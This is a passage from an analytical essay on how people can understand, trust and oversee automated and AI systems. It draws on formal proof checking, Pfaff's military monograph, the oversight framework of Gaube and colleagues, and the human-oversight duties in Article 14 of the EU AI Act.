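Machine-checked proof is the clearest case. Mathematicians write a theorem and its definitions in a formal language, and a person or a program supplies a proof in the same language. A small program called a kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same regardless of who or what wrote the proof and whether anyone can follow it.

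In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and a large team then wrote out the whole argument in a form that software could check, and finished in 2014. Because of that check, someone who has never read the proof can now rely on the theorem more safely than the referees could after studying it.

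Such a person still has to understand what the theorem says. If someone mistranslates the conjecture into the formal language, the kernel will correctly certify the wrong statement. Of the four senses of understanding, the reader needs two, knowing the content of the conclusion and knowing what to do with it. They can rely on the kernel to check the grounds, and errors are likely only in a few places that specialists can inspect, such as the definitions and the kernel itself.

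Few of the conclusions operators receive can be checked this way. A kernel can verify that a statement follows from its premises, but whether "this track is an anti-radiation missile" is true depends on what is in the sky. Some claims about the world are still easy to check. For example, an analyst can look at a photograph to see whether a vehicle marked as a tank is one. For the rest, a reliabilist has to rely on the machine's record. To be 95% confident that a system is wrong in fewer than 1% of cases, one needs about 300 correct answers in a row, all from cases like those the system will handle next. The eleven engagements by US Patriot units in 2003 fall far short of that.

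People also rely on one another without following every step. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that as military robots become more autonomous, humans will move from controlling them to commanding them, much as officers state an aim and leave the method to subordinates. But a subordinate has usually learned the same doctrine as the officer and can answer questions about an unexpected choice. When an automated conclusion lies beyond the operator's knowledge, the operator and the system may have too little knowledge in common for questions and answers to help.

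### Pfaff on conclusions that nobody can check in time

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, examines when commanders should trust the outputs of AI systems. Pfaff, a retired colonel and philosopher, accepts past performance as a basis for trusting outputs that people can verify, such as the identification of a tank, but not for trusting plans, forecasts or judgments of an enemy's intentions. Nobody can know beforehand whether a plan will work, and the result may not settle whether it was a good one, because the best available plan may fail and a plan based on a spurious correlation may succeed.

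Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which more data may not resolve. For mysteries, he would judge the whole system of people, data and machines by how well it fits its environment, and he proposes measures for three kinds of fit. Representational fit is whether the system shows the situation and its own uncertainty accurately and in a usable form. Inferential fit is whether it helps people form and test plausible hypotheses. Adaptive fit is whether decisions improve as results come in. In his view, commanders "do not need total explainability" because they already use many tools whose workings they do not know.

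Some of these measures are easy to calculate. For detecting anomalies Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are real (P) with the share of real events that produce an alert (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The pump software described earlier scores about 0.26 in the newer plant, where faults are rare, and 0.77 in the older one. This difference supports Pfaff's view that trust should depend on the setting as well as the machine.

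Pfaff's measures for hypotheses are harder to defend when a conclusion goes beyond what the staff know. He wants staff to list competing explanations, score how well each accounts for the evidence, and check its coherence with existing knowledge and doctrine. He also uses "cognitive resonance", which measures how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations. Coherence and resonance would both give a higher score to a wrong conclusion that everybody expected than to a correct one that nobody on the staff had a frame for. Aboard the *Vincennes*, for example, a mistaken report of an attacking fighter might have scored well on both.

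Pfaff's own example shows the difficulty. In 1863 the Union general Ulysses S. Grant left his supply lines to attack Vicksburg and took the city, against accepted principles and the judgment of his subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman. Pfaff concedes that the move may have been a gamble, but thinks Grant saw possibilities that others missed. He expects AI to put commanders in similar positions more often. A staff that scored Grant's plan on how well it fit doctrine would probably have rejected it.

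He answers this partly with feedback. Staffs would score the system again in every decision cycle and watch the trend, and the fit would only need to be better than the enemy's. This works for choices that recur, such as which targets to look for next, but a commander gets few chances to learn from campaigns like Vicksburg. Pfaff proposes these measures but reports no trial of them. He also leaves open who is responsible for a mistake. Commanders held responsible for everything they should have known may avoid systems they cannot fully understand, but holding them responsible only for what they could have known may let a machine's opacity excuse human failure.

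### What oversight requires

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary to reduce risk. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so appointing an overseer is not enough. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar, and the group includes Tim Miller, Harmanpreet Kaur and Tim Schrills, whose work on evaluative AI, explanation and control loops was discussed earlier.

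Oversight can succeed in three increasingly demanding ways. People may take over when the system fails, catch its errors, or work with it so well that together they outperform either alone. In the pooled experiments on people and AI, this third kind of success was rare when people chose among set options.

Monitoring works only if the relevant cues are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. Intervention works only if the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and some action is possible in the time left. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, and the sequence from available cues to noticed and then interpreted ones resembles Endsley's levels. Frames matter at the interpretation step, which Gaube and colleagues say depends on prior beliefs and experience, among other things.

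Several of the cues on their list concern the machine more than the subject, such as outputs that depart from the usual pattern, or inputs unlike the data on which developers trained the system. An overseer who cannot judge a conclusion might still notice that the system is working outside its tested range. That would help in the hardest case, but a machine can also be wrong without giving any such sign. In the fourth game against Lee, AlphaGo made a serious mistake on move 79. According to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, the program's estimate of its chances did not reflect the mistake until about move 87, so a person watching only that estimate would have found out about eight moves late.

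The framework also spreads oversight over several layers. A radiologist may correct one report, developers may watch for a decline in accuracy over months, and a compliance officer may order retraining. This partly solves the problem of missing frames, because an error that makes no sense to one person may be familiar to another who has seen many more cases. It helps only if the slower layers can act before the harm occurs. For systems made of many AI agents, Gaube and colleagues accept that people may be unable to oversee them in real time, and suggest building in limits before use.

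They tried out the framework by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem for the other to handle. The exercise shows that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but showing that it helps organizations catch more errors would require comparing organizations that use it with those that do not.

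### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively during use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. The Act excludes systems built solely for military purposes, so it would not cover a Patriot battery or the systems Pfaff discusses.

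Article 14 requires providers to supply a system in a form that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate," to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Organizations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

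Most of these duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but in July 2026 an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to standalone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, 2026). The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to set out how providers can comply.

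On an information-processing account, much of Article 14 looks achievable. Providers can describe a system's known weaknesses, display the readings behind an output and install a stop control, and employers can limit how much one person has to watch. The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is more doubtful. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training and instructions did not prevent the bias, and a person can know about it and still have no reason to doubt a particular output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, object that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A reviewer with a hundred cases to clear in a morning, for example, will probably rely on the system even after being warned about the bias.

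Data-frame theory implies that a provider cannot by itself fulfil the duty to enable correct interpretation. The provider can document the conditions in which a detector fails, but the knowledge of medicine or policing that gives an output its meaning has to come from the person the employer appoints. The duty seems realistic where such people exist and have time to think. If no available person has a frame for the conclusion, an overseer can still understand the conclusion as stated, know how often the system has been wrong, and refuse to act on the output. It is not yet clear whether regulators will count that as correct interpretation.

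For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration and border control. Suppose each person wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only one in 25. But both start from a match that the software proposed, perhaps because of a strong resemblance that misleads them in the same way, so their joint error rate could stay close to one in five. Showing each checker several candidates without marking the software's choice would make their judgments less dependent on it.
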